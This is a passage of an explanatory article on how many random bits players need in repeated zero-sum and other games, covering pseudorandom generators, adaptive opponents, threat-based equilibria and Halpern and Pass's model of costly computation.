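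A result of Kalyanaraman and Umans seems to conflict with this. They describe a way to play T rounds of a zero-sum game with n actions per player, using a number of random bits proportional to log n + log log T + log(1/ε). They state that the player does almost as well on average as with the best fixed strategy, even if the opponent adapts. Their method makes the draws almost pairwise independent, like the three bits from a two-bit seed. This keeps the average result close to its expected value only if the opponent's strategies don't depend on the draws, and their proof treats those strategies as fixed at this step.

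An opponent who watches the player's moves can use them to predict later ones. In the three-bit example, anyone who has seen the first two bits knows the third. Budinich and Fortnow's argument implies that a player with 40 random bits for 10,000 rounds of Matching Pennies loses at least 9,960 points on average to an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is safe against an opponent who doesn't react to the player's actual moves, but the stated guarantee for adaptive opponents is too strong.

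### Opponents with limited time

The opponent who lists every possible result of the coin tosses needs an enormous amount of computation. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players must run in polynomial time and one-way functions exist, far fewer coins are enough. For every positive δ, each player needs only n^δ random bits in a long enough game of n rounds, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies. With δ = 1/2, that would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds.

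Both players stretch their seeds with a cryptographic generator. As long as the seeds stay secret, no fast strategy can win noticeably more often than it loses against the generator's output, even though each player knows the other's program. A strategy that did would win some particular round noticeably more than half the time. Playing it against a string and checking who wins that round would then be a polynomial-time test that the generator fails, because the strategy would win that round only half the time against real coin tosses.

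The converse also holds. Without one-way functions there are no cryptographic generators, so by Yao's theorem a small circuit can predict some of a player's pseudorandom moves noticeably better than chance. The opponent can profit by using this circuit. Hubáček and colleagues extend this to every zero-sum game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. Their opponent uses an algorithm by Naor and Rothblum to learn what the seed implies about the next move, after a number of rounds proportional to the seed's length. The opponent plays safe until it has learned enough, then uses what it has learned in a single round. This guarantees a gain, but the average gain per round is tiny in a long game. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time opponent can win a fixed amount per round, as an opponent with unlimited computation can.

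Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and P = NP would rule them out. Even then, pseudorandom play might still be safe in practice. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

A player can use even fewer random bits if it computes for longer than its opponent. Budinich and Fortnow consider an n-round game in which one player has only M log₂ n random bits but may run for any polynomial time, while the other has n^δ random bits but may take at most nᵏ steps. The first player uses a derandomization generator, and the second uses a cryptographic one. If M is large enough compared with k, neither can gain much by switching strategies. With M = 6, the first player would need only about 60 random bits for 1,000 rounds. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that some problem in E is exponentially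 hard for circuits.

### Games that need few coins

In a zero-sum game, the players need fresh randomness in every round. For example, the lopsided version of Matching Pennies requires each player to play heads with probability 1/4, an entropy of 0.81 bits. Hubáček and colleagues' theorem implies that 100 rounds take at least 81 bits per player. The theorem covers any game whose equilibria give each player no more than the worst payoff the others can force on it.

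If each player does better than this in some equilibrium, the others can threaten to force a player who deviates down to the lower payoff, and this threat can replace most of the coins. Hubáček and colleagues prove that such games have repeated equilibria in which the total randomness doesn't grow with the number of rounds, if the game is long enough. Their example adds two actions to Matching Pennies. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

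| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which gives each an average payoff of 0. In the repeated game, both can cooperate in every round except the last, where each tosses one coin to choose between heads and tails. If either player departs from this plan before the last round, the other plays "punish" from then on.

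A player who plays heads or tails instead of cooperating gains 3 points once. It then gets at most −3 in each later round, so it loses at least 3 points even if only the last round is left. Neither player therefore has a reason to depart from the plan, and each needs only one coin toss however long the game is. In all the earlier rounds, each player can predict both moves with certainty, which does no harm because neither wants to hide its move from the other.

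### When randomizing has a price

So far, players have had a limited supply of coins but could toss them without penalty. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study games in which players choose programs and the computation lowers their payoffs. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. Running a deterministic program subtracts 1 point, and running a randomized one subtracts 2.

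This game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some single move earns at least as much on average as any mixture, and the deduction for playing it is one point smaller. So neither player would randomize in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching.

The same argument works for any extra penalty on randomizing, however small. Nash's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that a mixture's payoff is the average of its actions' payoffs, and here the penalty is also subtracted. But if the extra penalty is only 0.01 points, two players who choose evenly among the three moves can each gain at most 0.01 points by switching.

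An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomness isn't penalized directly. Halpern and Pass consider a variant in which computation lowers a player's payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. The players have fair coins, but no fixed number of tosses gives a probability of exactly 1/3, because T tosses produce only multiples of 1/2ᵀ. A player could get exact thirds by tossing twice, assigning rock, paper and scissors to three of the four results, and starting again after two tails, but a long run of tails could use up the penalty-free steps. An equilibrium would require exact thirds, and any program that produces them has some chance of incurring the penalty, so switching to a fixed move that avoids it is slightly better. The expected penalty is tiny, because the chance of needing more than ten pairs of tosses is only about one in a million. Halpern and Pass also give conditions under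 which an equilibrium must exist, the most important of which is that randomizing carries no penalty.

Penalizing prediction can instead make pseudorandom play an equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's model of tennis, the server picks left or right each round, and the receiver may guess which. The receiver wins a point from the server for a correct guess and loses one to the server for a wrong guess. The server incurs a huge penalty for using more random bits than a short seed contains. The receiver incurs a small penalty for guessing at all and a huge one for using too much computation.

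Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and no receiver within the computing limit can guess the generator's next bit with probability above 0.5001. Guessing in all 1,000 rounds would gain the receiver at most 0.2 points on average, while the small penalty in this case is 1.1 points. So the receiver does best not to guess, and the server has no reason to use better randomness. Halpern and Pass suggest that a similar tradeoff may explain why professional tennis players switch sides more often than a fair coin would. A receiver could exploit the pattern, but working it out might take more concentration than it is worth.
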